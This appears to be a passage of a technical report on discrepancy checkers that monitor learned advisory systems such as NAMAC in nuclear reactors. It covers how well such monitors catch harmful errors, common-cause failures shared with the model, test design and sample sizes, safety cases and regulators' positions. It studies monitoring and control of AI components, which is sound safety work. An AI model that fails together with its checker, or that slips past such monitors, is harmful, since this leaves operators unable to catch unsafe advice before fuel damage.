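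None of these safeguards helps when the diagnosis is wrong. If a power meter and a secondary-loop sensor fail together, PRO-AID can wrongly diagnose a fault in the outlet thermometer. The language model then accurately explains which residuals moved and why they match a thermometer fault, so an operator who checks the explanation against the residuals will find that it fits. According to Argonne National Laboratory, PRO-AID automatically stops using a sensor it has diagnosed as failed, so it would discard the good thermometer and keep using the bad power meter. A more useful explanation would mention the double failure and suggest a reading that could distinguish it from a thermometer fault, such as one from a second power meter.

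### Effects on operators' decisions

A clear explanation can help an operator spot bad advice or make the advice more convincing. There appears to be no published measurement of which effect is stronger for a reactor discrepancy checker.

The closest studies tested an operator aid that was based on PRO-AID and did not use a language model. In *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)*, Ulrich, Lew and colleagues (2017) brought three crews of three licensed operators to a full-scale control room simulator. The display highlighted the suspected component and showed live readings beside each step of the procedure. In the first study, two crews faced the same kind of fault on their usual control board and on upgraded ones, so after the first run they had some idea of what to expect. With so few operators, the researchers relied on discussion instead of performance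 scores.

The operators wanted to see how PRO-AID reached its diagnosis so that they could check it. They also worried about a "keyhole effect", in which they would focus on the computerized procedure and miss other information. A chat window could well have the same effect, since the operator has to read and type while the plant keeps changing. Idaho National Laboratory's *Staying Ahead of the Curve* (2024) mentions a further assessment in which operators from the Palo Verde plant in Arizona handled simulated faults with and without PRO-AID. That comparison covers the whole tool, so even a large benefit would not show what the explanations contributed.

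In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) reviewed 41 papers and concluded that nobody had yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear plants affect trust in language models. In other settings, higher risk made people rely on automation more in some studies and less in others. The team was running experiments on whether colour-coding a model's answers changes how people use them.

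Other industries have better evidence. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports two experiments in which factory workers and medical experts inspected images with help from an AI system. Some saw only its prediction, and others also saw a heatmap of the areas behind it. The heatmaps improved performance, and the factory workers alone made 9,600 assessments. Reactor operators may benefit less, because they can't look at the fuel to check an explanation the way a factory worker can look for a defect at the highlighted spot on a circuit board.

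Two studies come closer to control-room work. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) studied explanations and the AI's accuracy in diagnosing anomalies. They describe the effects of explanations as not fully understood. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) used a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group received the likely cause of a failure and a suggested response, even before the alarm, while the other had only the procedures. Because the first group received both the cause and the suggestion, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the explanation.

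A medical experiment offers a better model for a reactor trial. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) gave each participant twelve emergency cases, some without AI help, some with AI-organized information and some with recommendations as well. Nine of each participant's twelve recommendations were right and three were deliberately wrong. The researchers chose that ratio to include enough errors to reveal over-reliance, but not so many that people stopped trusting the system. They put the wrong advice in borderline cases, where a real system would be most likely to err.

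A reactor version could give operators a series of pump faults, include a few wrong diagnoses, and show explanations to only half of the operators. It would need far more operators than the PRO-AID studies, whose three crews had nine in total. Suppose operators accept wrong advice 30% of the time without an explanation and 50% of the time with one. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the trial would need about 90 decisions on wrong advice in each group. At three such decisions per operator, that is about 60 operators, and more if each person's decisions tend to be alike.

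## Testing whether the checker catches the errors that matter

A checker should raise an alarm for errors that would cause harm, early enough to prevent it, and rarely otherwise. Measuring this requires test cases where we know, independently of the checker, whether harm would have followed. The NAMAC team's broadest test included many cases but did not independently establish which would have led to harm.

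### The 46 pump faults

After the demonstration run in their 2021 paper, Lin and colleagues ran NAMAC on 46 versions of the pump fault. They described each fault by its size (the percentage of torque the pump lost) and its speed (the percentage lost per second). For each fault, they compared the forecast for the recommended action with the simulated reactor's response.

The forecast errors grew sharply when the pump lost all its torque and when the torque fell faster than 5% per second. The training data stopped at a 98% loss, so a total loss was just outside it. Lin and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the simulated plant's complicated behaviour once the two pumps' torques differ by more than 500 newton-metres. With the healthy pump at its normal torque, the difference reaches 500 newton-metres when the other pump has lost about 79% of its torque, so the training range included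 part of this difficult region.

In three cases a discrepancy factor, the checker's measure of forecast error, exceeded its 10% limit. All three were total losses at 10% per second, and the paper doesn't explain how they differed from one another.

It is also unclear which factor exceeded the limit. The sentence reporting the result uses the symbol for fuel temperature twice, once for a factor that stayed below 10% in every case and once for the factor that didn't. One of the two must be a misprint for core power. The equation number beside the first symbol belongs to power, which suggests that fuel temperature exceeded the limit. But that would require a typical error of more than 60.6 °C, and power varies far more than fuel temperature in the team's data, so a misprint in the second symbol is at least as likely. If the second symbol is the misprint, the temperature comparison would not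 have raised an alarm for any of the 46 faults.

The team calculated these errors from the simulator's own fuel temperatures. A working checker would have to use the diagnosis twin's estimate instead, so the test left out one of the components most likely to mislead the checker.

### Errors in the scores

Lin and colleagues also calculated a "decision error", which measures how far the forecast score of the recommended action was from the score it earned:

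*ε* = √[(1/*N*) Σ (*R̂*ⱼ − *R*ⱼ)²] / *R*

Here *R̂*ⱼ is the score at time step *j* from the forecast, *R*ⱼ is the score from the simulated plant, *N* is the number of steps and *R* is the score used for scaling. They applied a limit of 20%. All cases met it for pump torque and 75% did for fuel temperature, but only half did for core power.

Lin and colleagues reply that the power bands were too narrow. Suppose power falls by 9%, which scores 5 points, but the twin forecasts a fall of 11%, which scores 1. The forecast is wrong by only 1.2 MW, but the decision error is 4/5, or 80%, if it is scaled by the true score. An error like this would break the 20% limit if it lasted more than about 16 seconds of a 250-second transient. Wider bands cut the average decision error for power from 1.07 to 0.004. Lin and colleagues add that they weren't looking for the best bands and that the scoring needs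 further study.

This explanation of the power result is convincing. It also shows that the decision error is a poor measure of safety, because its size depends heavily on where the bands lie. Fuel temperature has the same problem. If the forecast is 614 °C and the fuel reaches 616 °C, the forecast score is 5 and the true score is 1, a decision error of 400%. If the forecast is 620 °C and the fuel reaches 684 °C, both scores are 1 and the decision error is zero, although the fuel is one degree from its limit.

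The decision error also doesn't show whether NAMAC picked the wrong action, because it covers only the action NAMAC recommended. The team would have had to simulate every option for every fault to find out whether another would have done better. With up to 300 options per fault, that is at most 13,800 runs, not many more than the 12,300 in the project's three databases.

The paper's conclusion reports that an average of 96% of cases met the requirements for forecasts and 67% met those for scores, but neither number is a detection rate. The source of the 67% isn't obvious, since the figures for the separate scores average 62.5% without torque and 75% with it.

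### What the alarms can't show

A detection rate is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm. Lin and colleagues don't report which of the 46 cases were harmful, for example because the fuel would have passed 685 °C, so the rate can't be calculated from their count of three cases over the alarm limit and 43 under it. The checker caught every harmful case if those three were the only ones, but it missed three quarters of the harmful cases if there were nine others. If the fuel stayed below 685 °C in all 46 cases, all three alarms were false.

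The results for the 46 faults also don't show when an alarm would have sounded, even though Lin and colleagues wanted the checker in the 2020 design to monitor the reactor continuously.

The test also covered few kinds of error. The sensors worked, the simulator carried out each recommended action, and the test could not reveal errors in GOTHIC because GOTHIC had also generated the training data.

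### A better test

A more informative test would work roughly as follows:

1. Engineers fix the checker's rules and limits before the test and don't adjust them afterwards. If they tune a limit on the test cases, they need new cases.
2. They inject each type of error separately: an unfamiliar fault, a drifting thermometer, a biased diagnosis, a wrong forecast, a forbidden action, an order that the pump doesn't carry out.
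3. They run every case once with the checker's alarm disconnected, to see what would have happened without it. A case counts as harmful if the true fuel temperature passes 685 °C or the reactor fails to shut down when it should.
4. They run it again with the checker connected. In a harmful case, an alarm counts only if it leaves enough time for a scram to prevent the damage. In a harmless case, any alarm is a false alarm.
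5. They report misses and false alarms for each type of error, because a good result for pump faults could hide a bad one for sensors.

The harm label in step 3 must not depend on the twins or on the checker's own limits. The 685 °C limit comes from the reactor's operating requirements, so nobody can move it to improve the result, whereas Wang and colleagues could have moved the error limit in their coverage tests.

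The harmless cases need to be chosen as carefully as the harmful ones. If every harmful case is a sudden total loss of torque and every harmless one is steady operation, almost any checker will separate them. A better test pairs harmful cases with similar harmless ones, such as a thermometer that drifts by 20 °C with one that drifts by 2 °C, or a pump that never speeds up with one that speeds up five seconds late.

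Engineers can partly avoid the shared-simulator problem by changing the simulated plant after training the twins. For example, they could reduce heat transfer from the fuel to the sodium or increase the failing pump's resistance to flow. The simulated plant would then differ from the twins' training data in a known way, much as a real reactor would differ from it. Using a separate simulation program would be better, and using measurements from a reactor would be best.

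### How many cases are enough

A short run of successes says little about rare misses. If a checker misses a share *p* of harmful errors, the chance that it catches *n* independent ones in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate consistent with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is therefore the value for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small miss rates this is close to *p* = 3/*n*.

| Harmful cases, all caught | Miss rate that is still possible |
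|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 46 | 6.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At most three of the 46 pump fault cases raised an alarm. Even if those three were the only harmful ones, so that the checker caught every harmful error, its miss rate for such errors could still be as high as 63%. If all 46 had been harmful and the checker had caught them all, that upper limit would have been about 6%.

To show that a checker misses fewer than one harmful error in 1,000, engineers need to test it on about 3,000 harmful cases without a miss. If it misses one, they need about 4,740. That is practical in a simulator, since the project had already run 12,300 transients. However, most randomly chosen faults may be harmless. If one in ten is harmful, getting 3,000 harmful cases takes about 30,000 runs, unless engineers pick severe faults and account for that selection in the calculation.

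The cases must also be independent draws from the errors that the plant could face. Three thousand pump faults that differ by a fraction of a newton-metre amount to little more than one case. Pump faults also cannot show how the checker handles a broken thermometer, so each type of error needs its own 3,000 cases.

A low false alarm rate takes longer to demonstrate. To show with the same confidence that a continuously running checker raises at most one false alarm in ten years, engineers need about 30 years of normal operation without a false alarm. Ten similar reactors could supply that in three years. A simulator could supply it sooner, but only if its noise and sensor faults are realistic.

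### Faults that defeat both the model and the checker

Suppose NAMAC gives harmful advice in one recommendation in 100 and the checker misses one harmful error in 100. If the two fail independently, harmful advice gets through once in 10,000 recommendations. Now suppose a drifting thermometer also causes both to fail together once in 1,000 recommendations. The total rises to about 11 in 10,000, and eliminating all the checker's other misses would lower it only to 10. When a common-cause failure is this frequent, further work on those other misses has little benefit.

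Nobody has measured how often the NAMAC twins and their checker fail together. The best evidence on joint failures in general comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote. With only two programs, the system works much like a discrepancy checker, stopping or switching to a backup when their outputs differ. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention such a pair in the wing controls of the Airbus A310. They also cite a proposal to use the method in a system that would shut down a fast breeder reactor after a cooling disturbance, a problem very close to NAMAC's.

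The method's promised reliability depends on separately written programs failing independently. To test this, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases, and then all 27 ran on the same million random cases.

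Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when the computer rounds. Several forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180°, not only when it is 0°. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in understanding, not to the written specification. Separating the teams didn't prevent shared faults, since all of those in the early analysis involved programs from both universities.

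Knight and Leveson judged each program against a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests. Earlier experimenters had sometimes assumed that two programs were right whenever they agreed, which would have hidden any mistake the programs shared. A checker test that treats GOTHIC's results as correct likewise can't detect mistakes shared with GOTHIC.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. The 48 accepted programs came from a range of models and agent systems and were written in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

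Redundancy still helped. A single program failed 387 times in a million on average, and a majority vote among three failed 131 times, about a third as often. More than two thirds of the possible trios never failed. But if failures had been independent, voting would have reduced them by a factor of more than a thousand. Dividing the 115 expected coincidences among all the pairs of programs implies that an average trio would then have failed only about 0.3 times.

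A rule such as "fuel below 685 °C" is much simpler than a neural network and does a different job, so the two are less likely to share a reasoning mistake than two versions of the same program. But every program in these experiments received correct inputs, whereas NAMAC's twins and checker can all receive the same false reading and so fail together. The experiments therefore can't provide a joint failure rate for NAMAC, but they show that it is unsafe to multiply the two failure rates without evidence that the failures are independent.

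To measure common-cause failures, engineers have to inject each fault before the data splits, so that it reaches both the twins and the checker. If they add 10 °C to the thermometer signal that reaches the twins but leave the checker's copy alone, the checker has a clean reading to compare with and will look better than it is. When the twins and the checker both fail, engineers should look for the cause, because a shared thermometer calls for another sensor, but two unrelated weaknesses have to be repaired separately. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) includes a manual search for common faults, because two programs can fail on the same case for different reasons.

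### Tests on a real reactor

Simulated readings are usually too clean. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) notes that real reactor data is hard to find and that most nuclear studies use nearly perfect simulated data instead. Some of the checks have been tested on real readings, the logical rules on recordings from Three Mile Island and PRO-AID on readings from a power plant's feedwater heaters and a sodium loop. None of those tests included a learned model recommending actions for a reactor.

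The closest approach so far is at Purdue University's research reactor, PUR-1. In *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026) describe a twin that combines physics simulations with learned models and updates every second from the reactor's instruments. They ran it while operators twice raised the power from zero to 10% and then 65% of full power and brought it back to zero. The twin's power differed from the measured power by 9.2% on average. The researchers attribute this mainly to control rod calibration and to errors that build up from one model to the next.

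The percentages are calculated slightly differently, but a 10% alarm limit like NAMAC's would be barely above that everyday error. Engineers would have to improve the twin or accept frequent false alarms.

PUR-1 also provides a rare measurement of how much testing against a simulator can understate a learned model's error. One of the twin's neural networks predicts the neutron flux, the density of neutron traffic, throughout the core. Its average error was 3.62% against the simulation it was trained on, but 17.81% against real measurements from more than 60 gold foils, which become radioactive in proportion to the flux they receive.

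Part of the difference may come from location, because the first figure covers the whole simulated region and the foils were at the edge of the core. But the simulation differed from the foil measurements by only 6.75%, so the network was much less accurate at those positions than the simulation it was trained on. If the team had tested the network only against the simulation, as Lin and colleagues did with NAMAC, they would have reported an error of 3.62%.

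The PUR-1 twin has its own alarm, which squares the difference between the predicted and measured signals and divides by the variance expected from noise. With the settings in the paper's example, the alarm sounds when the result exceeds 3.84, which noise alone causes 5% of the time. At one reading a second, that would be 180 false alarms an hour, so Theos and colleagues allow an extra margin and suggest counting alarms over time to distinguish lasting faults from passing ones. They show how the alarm behaves in normal operation and when the network loses data, but they don't give a detection rate for harmful errors, which can't be worked out from the false-alarm rate alone.

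The twin sends its commands to a separate device in PUR-1's pool, which moves a small test rod and changes the reactor's power slightly. The twin can't move the reactor's control rods. PUR-1 would be a good place to try a checker. Engineers could order the test rod to move, disconnect its motor and see whether the checker detected the fault, with little danger if it didn't. They could not reproduce NAMAC's pump fault, because water circulates through PUR-1's core naturally, without a pump.

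Real equipment also produces faults that a designer might not think to simulate. The ultrasonic sensor that measures the test rod's position occasionally gave false readings because of reflections from nearby objects, until the team moved the sensor and smoothed its signal. Theos and colleagues conclude that testing a model before installation isn't enough, since the plant can change in ways that the model's training data doesn't cover.

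Other researchers at PUR-1 have deliberately falsified its signals. In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025), they designed false data to make the reactor appear shut down while it was running at high power. The detection program received the same data as the operators, so this tested a shared fault, and the researchers had an independent label because they knew the reactor's real state. The work on replay attacks covers a subtler case, in which an attacker plays back old readings. Those readings were all genuine when recorded, so they will still satisfy a heat balance if the attacker replays every signal together.

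*Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization* (2025) takes a similar approach to classifying cyber events on a live reactor, and notes that few studies of detecting such events have used experimental data. All this work concerns tampering, so a checker for advice from a machine learning model would need its own trials, but the equipment for injecting a known error into a real reactor's data already exists.

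### Which checks catch which errors

The table shows how well four kinds of check catch the errors that can arise in the pump-fault case. "Rules and limits" covers both the Three Mile Island program and NAMAC's temperature limit, and "sensor balances" means PRO-AID and similar methods. Entries in ordinary type come from published tests, some of which covered only a single case, and entries in italics are inferred from how the check works. "Partly caught" means the check flagged some errors and missed others, and "untested" means neither a test nor the check's design shows whether it would catch the error.

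| Error | Coverage check | Rules and limits | Comparison with forecast | Sensor balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State outside the training data | Partly caught | Missed in some fast pump faults | Partly caught: 3 of 46 cases over the limit, harm unknown | *Missed* |
| Bad sensor | Untested | Untested | Untested | Caught, for single errors of 3–10 °C |
| Wrong diagnosis from sound sensors | Partly caught | *Missed* | Untested | *Missed* |
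| Wrong forecast | Untested | *Missed if the forecast looks safe* | Partly caught, in the same 3 cases | *Missed* |
| Forbidden or impossible action | *Missed* | Partly caught: no rule against cutting injection, but advice to restore it | *Missed if the plant responds as forecast* | *Missed* |
| Action ordered but not carried out | Partly caught | Caught, for one stuck valve | *Missed on fuel temperature at a 10% limit* | *Missed* |
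| Wrong ranking of sound options | *Missed* | *Missed* | *Missed* | *Missed* |
| Wrong fuel temperatures in the simulator that trained both twins | *Missed* | *Missed* | *Missed* | *Missed* |

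## Making the safety case to operators and regulators

No check in the pump-fault case catches every error, so anyone who wants to install one has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This argument, which engineers call a safety case, consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and the reasoning that connects the two. The claim might be that following NAMAC's advice during a loss of flow won't take the fuel above 685 °C. If the evidence is a set of simulated runs, the reasoning has to include an explanation of why the simulation behaves like the reactor.

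For a discrepancy checker, the main claim depends on at least five others:

1. The checker raises an alarm for nearly all harmful errors, early enough to act.
2. The response, such as a scram, then keeps the fuel within its limit.
3. The faults that mislead the learned model rarely mislead the checker as well.
4. False alarms are rare enough that operators keep trusting the checker.
5. All of this stays true as the plant ages and engineers retrain the model.

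Each claim needs its own evidence. A thousand successful tests with working sensors support the first claim but do nothing for the third.

British plant owners also have to show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so a tolerable risk isn't enough if a sensible alternative would reduce it further. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, gives three ways to justify an AI component: its failures are harmless, other parts of the system prevent the harm, or the component removes larger risks than it adds. A discrepancy checker fits the second justification.

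Adelard points out that even a random number generator would be safe if every possible output were safe, so the owner must also show that the AI does better than a conventional alternative. The 2020 demonstration of NAMAC compared following NAMAC's advice with doing nothing. A safety case would need a comparison with the written emergency procedure, or with a fixed rule for speeding up the healthy pump.

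### Evidence from the development process

Some of the evidence comes from how engineers built the system. Lin, Dinh and Bao (2020), in *On the Formalization of Development and Assessment Process for Digital Twins*, adapted a process that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had published for programs that simulate reactor accidents. Their version has five steps:

1. Set requirements for the twins and for the control system.
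2. Build a knowledge base of simulated transients, plant data and procedures.
3. Train the twins.
4. Test each twin separately, then test the assembled system.
5. Decide whether the results are good enough. If not, return to whichever step needs correcting.

Testing the assembled system was useful because it showed that NAMAC gave both overcautious and unsafe advice for unfamiliar pump faults. When tested separately, both twins had average errors below 5%, even though the test data included points outside their training range. The system tests also linked the twins' errors to failed sensors, the length of the input history and the error level at which training stopped.

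Lin and colleagues conclude that the process can reveal errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. This is plausible, but they had no comparison team working without it, so the study can't show how many of the errors ordinary testing would have found. They also placed this version of NAMAC at the first of three maturity stages, where assessment is largely qualitative and relies on expert judgement.

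### How Wang and colleagues scored NAMAC

Wang and colleagues tried to quantify the evidence about NAMAC. They defined trustworthiness as assurance that the system will work as expected, and began with an ontology, a map of concepts and the links between them. Its top level has six concerns: reliability, security, safety, resilience, privacy and explainability. They considered only safety and reduced it to whether NAMAC gives correct recommendations. They assumed that the recommendations always arrive on time and that NAMAC lists and ranks its options perfectly.

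They then converted the ontology into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked statements in which the belief in each statement depends on the beliefs in the statements that support it. For the development stage, they rated eight kinds of evidence. A high rating counts as 100% belief, medium as 70%, low as 20% and no evidence as zero. The belief in each higher statement is a weighted average of the beliefs below it.

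The table traces the calculation. The paper's text doesn't give the weight for NAMAC's structure, but a weight of 30% reproduces the published total.

| Statement | Rating | Belief | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator represents the reactor's geometry | Medium | 70% | 7% | 4.9 |
| Its physical models are adequate | Medium | 70% | 7% | 4.9 |
| Experiments confirm its results | Low | 20% | 7% | 1.4 |
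| Its uncertainty is known and acceptable | Low | 20% | 7% | 1.4 |
| The training plan is sound | Medium | 70% | 10.5% | 7.4 |
| The networks' settings are well chosen | High | 100% | 10.5% | 10.5 |
| The twins' uncertainty is acceptable | Low | 20% | 7% | 1.4 |
| The whole system's risk is acceptable | Low | 20% | 7% | 1.4 |
| The requirements are right | Assumed | 100% | 7% | 7.0 |
| NAMAC's structure is adequate | Assumed | 100% | 30% | 30.0 |
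| **Total** | | | | **70** |

More than half of the 70 points come from the two assumptions. Removing them and scaling up the other weights to compensate gives a score of 53%. The assumption about requirements is particularly generous, because the NAMAC team had not done the work that would support it, and missing evidence scores zero on the paper's own scale.

The only high rating is also doubtful, because it is for the automatic search for the networks' settings, and that search made the prognosis twin less accurate on unfamiliar transients.

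A weighted average also lets strong evidence compensate for weak evidence. The score would fall by only 1.4 points if nobody had compared the simulator with an experiment, even though well-chosen network settings can't make up for a simulator that is wrong.

For a running system, Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the probabilities, because every check has to pass and every assumption behind the checks has to hold. The two alarm limits contribute 0.9 each. The coverage check contributes 0.99 for the fuel temperature estimate and 0.99 for the recent cladding temperatures that the prognosis twin uses as input (cladding is the metal around the fuel). The product is 0.79.

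The second 0.99 is the approximate probability of five good estimates in a row, which the prognosis twin needs. The team counted successful runs of five directly because errors cluster in time. Treating the errors as independent would have given 0.99⁵, or about 0.95.

This score expresses confidence in the argument, and the researchers describe it as a lower limit. It does not mean that one recommendation in five is wrong. It is also less responsive to the plant than it appears, because each check counts as either passed or failed. The score is 79% whenever all of them pass and zero otherwise, so a forecast that is wrong by 9% gets the same score as one that is wrong by 1%.

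The calculation sets the probability of working sensors to 1 and assumes that broken ones will be detected, although NAMAC had no sensor-failure detector. Lowering that probability to 0.9 would reduce the score to 71%.

The choice of formula affects the result even more than the individual judgements do. Multiplying the eight development ratings, as the researchers did for operation, would give about 0.05% instead of 70%. That figure is too low, since partly adequate evidence doesn't mean the system will probably fail. But two defensible methods give such different results that a regulator should not accept or reject NAMAC on the basis of either number.

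The model is more useful for identifying weaknesses. Wang and colleagues describe their ratings as subjective, but they published them, so a reviewer can substitute others and repeat the calculation. The calculation also shows where further work would help most. Raising "experiments confirm its results" from low to high would add 5.6 points, and full confidence in both alarm limits would raise the operating score from 79% to 98%.

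The NRC gave $500,000 to a related project led by Nam Dinh, one of Wang's co-authors. The project treats the trustworthiness of digital twins as a safety case that has to combine many kinds of evidence, some of which may conflict.

### Whether a checker reduces the burden of proof

Supporters of checkers argue that a simple, verified checker makes it acceptable to use a model that nobody can fully verify. Engineers can read a rule such as "reject any torque above 955 newton-metres" and test it completely. Retraining a network can change its behaviour unpredictably, but it does not change the rule. Judging a proposal can also be much easier than finding a good one. Adelard accepts this argument where conventional software can test each proposal before use, and notes that the AI might then be justifiable even if most of its proposals failed.

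Critics reply that a checker only shifts the burden of proof, because somebody must now show that its rules are complete, its sensors are sound and its limits are right. Much of this argument also comes from the consultancy Adelard. It advises against relying heavily on a detector of unfamiliar data, because the detector depends on the training data and so is subject to many of the same doubts as the model. Tight limits make a system easier to check but remove some of the benefit of using AI.

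The amount of testing a checker needs depends on what is known about the model, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose operators follow ten recommendations a year, and the owner wants bad advice to overheat the fuel no more than once in 10,000 years. If tests show that one recommendation in 100 is harmful, the checker can miss at most one in 1,000 harmful recommendations. Demonstrating that takes about 3,000 harmful test cases without a miss. If nobody has tested the model, the owner has to allow for every recommendation being harmful. The checker can then miss at most one in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 cases to demonstrate. A checker therefore reduces the evidence needed about the model, but without any such evidence, it is nearly impossible to show that the checker is reliable enough.

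The burden also depends on what information the checker needs. Engineers could estimate fuel temperature conservatively from power and flow. In EBR-II's normal state, sodium enters at 344 °C and warms by 99 °C, and the hottest fuel is about 163 °C hotter than the outgoing sodium. If power and that 163 °C gap stay the same, the fuel reaches 685 °C when the sodium warms by 178 °C, which happens when flow falls to 56% of normal. A rule that shuts the reactor down at some higher flow would need no neural network, and an engineer could check the reasoning on one page.

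However, reactor protection systems already shut reactors down based on measured power and flow, so a checker this simple would mostly duplicate them. NAMAC's checker is meant to warn earlier. That requires either a forecast or an estimate of something no instrument measures, and these are the hardest parts to verify.

The critics are therefore largely right about NAMAC's fuel-temperature check, which relies on a second neural network. They are less convincing about simpler checks, such as whether a proposed torque is within the pump's range or whether the pump has sped up as ordered. Shifting the burden of proof can also be worthwhile if it shifts to something engineers know how to verify. If a physics simulation made the final decision, its accuracy would still need to be proven, but the nuclear industry has far more experience validating simulations than validating neural networks.

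### Advice, control and safety functions

How much proof an owner needs depends on what the learned system is allowed to do.

| Use | Pump-fault example | What the safety case has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | NAMAC proposes a torque and the operator decides | The operator can recognize bad advice in time, and the advice won't delay a necessary scram |
| Control outside safety functions | Software sets the torque within a fixed range | Every setting is safe or a checker stops the harmful ones, and the protection system works regardless |
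| Safety function | Software decides whether to scram | The software itself works whenever the plant needs it |

In the first two uses, the safety case can depend mainly on conventional equipment. In the third, it depends on the learned component unless a conventional system can perform the same function. Adelard thinks AI will most likely not be an option for certain highly critical applications. It considers having a human approve the key decisions the most realistic arrangement for nuclear plants, though this may not suit systems that must act very quickly.

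Even a system that only gives advice can cause harm. Adelard gives the example of a diagnostic program that can't trip anything itself but influences the person who can. If NAMAC forecasts a safe peak, for instance, an operator who would otherwise have pressed the scram button may wait.

A checker also has to be independent of the learned system, so that one fault can't disable both. It would need its own computer and power supply, separate sensors for the most important quantities, and limits that the learned system can't change. If it can order a scram, its connection to the protection system must not be able to block one. The checker must also be diverse, meaning built differently from the model so that the two are less likely to share a mistake. Limits that another team derived from measurements would be more diverse than limits from GOTHIC, the simulator used to train the twins.

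NAMAC's comparison of core power partly meets these requirements, but its comparison of fuel temperature, in which one network checks another, does not.

### Regulators' positions in 2025 and 2026

**United States.** The NRC has no special rule for AI in reactor control. According to the NRC, a review published in October 2024 covered its regulations and more than 500 guides and found the existing framework generally sufficient. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), NRC data scientist Matt Dennis calls the regulations flexible enough to adapt, but the article reports that the agency was considering more specific requirements.

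*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) describes a review that found possible gaps in 71 guides, in eight categories. The categories include software for critical applications and "implied manual actions", where a guide assumes that a person will do something that software might do instead. The reviewers recommended new guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, and fail-safe design in safety systems. The recommendation on fail-safe design is the closest to a discrepancy checker.

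The NRC's working group preferred guidance to new regulations, which it ranked among its least preferred options, along with leaving things unchanged. Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both struggle to judge whether an application is complete. The agency has since practised on machine learning for monitoring equipment, a less demanding use than control. NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a March 2026 session on the draft report of this "tabletop" project, which the previous year's programme describes as a preliminary safety analysis.

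The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals and leaves plant owners to show how they meet them. It ran a seven-month sandbox in which regulators and companies worked through possible uses of AI before anyone applied for approval. The sandbox's two cases involved computer vision, and the discussions covered finding defects in radiographs and sorting waste. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports no fundamental reason why the proposed concepts would be incompatible with existing regulation, but the report is not a formal regulatory position.

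Some of ONR's findings apply directly to a checker. ONR notes that the wider system often needs protection in case the AI fails, and suggests strict controls at first, which owners can relax as they gain experience. For NAMAC, that could mean starting with tight alarm limits and accepting more false alarms. Owners also need a way to decide how much testing to repeat after a change to the plant, its data or the model.

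ONR is cautious about more serious uses. It says Adelard's research has so far found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. But ONR also says it now sees signs that good system design could support an adequate safety case for some applications. Together, these statements favour safety cases that rely on the system around the AI, which could include a checker.

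**Canada and international bodies.** The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission set out its position in a 2024 paper on principles, written jointly with the NRC and ONR. According to ONR, the paper covers existing engineering principles, human factors, system architecture, lifetime management and documentation of the safety case. MeriTalk reports that the three regulators also call for continuous monitoring and a modular approach. A modular design would let engineers replace the learned model without altering the component that checks it.

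The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) technical report *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* covers data, explainability and the human interface. In April 2026 the IAEA was preparing another, on safety and security, according to ONR.

The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body within the OECD, has gone further with a worked example. Regulators, companies and researchers drew up a mock safety case for AI that watches plant data in real time, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). The system looks for operational inconsistencies, according to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*. Here the AI is the checker, whereas in NAMAC a checker supervises the AI. An owner who wanted to use a learned checker would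 face the questions that come with each arrangement.

### Use in licensed power reactors

No licensed power reactor is publicly known to use a discrepancy checker to supervise a learned system that controls the plant. Owners don't publish every detail of their software, so an unreported trial is possible. But ONR found only limited examples of AI in operation at nuclear sites anywhere, particularly for safety-related functions, and a learned system controlling a power reactor would probably have attracted attention.

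Machine learning has come closer to use in licensed plants through maintenance. *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption* (Agarwal, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes work with the owner of the Salem plant in New Jersey on models that detect fouling in the plant's cooling water supply system. The team built a prototype display to help staff interpret the results, and planned to study a check for data outside the models' training range. A person still decides whether to clean the equipment, and a wrong diagnosis is likely to waste some labour or reduce efficiency. Using these models would provide useful experience with operators and data, but little evidence about a checker that has less than a minute to stop a harmful command.
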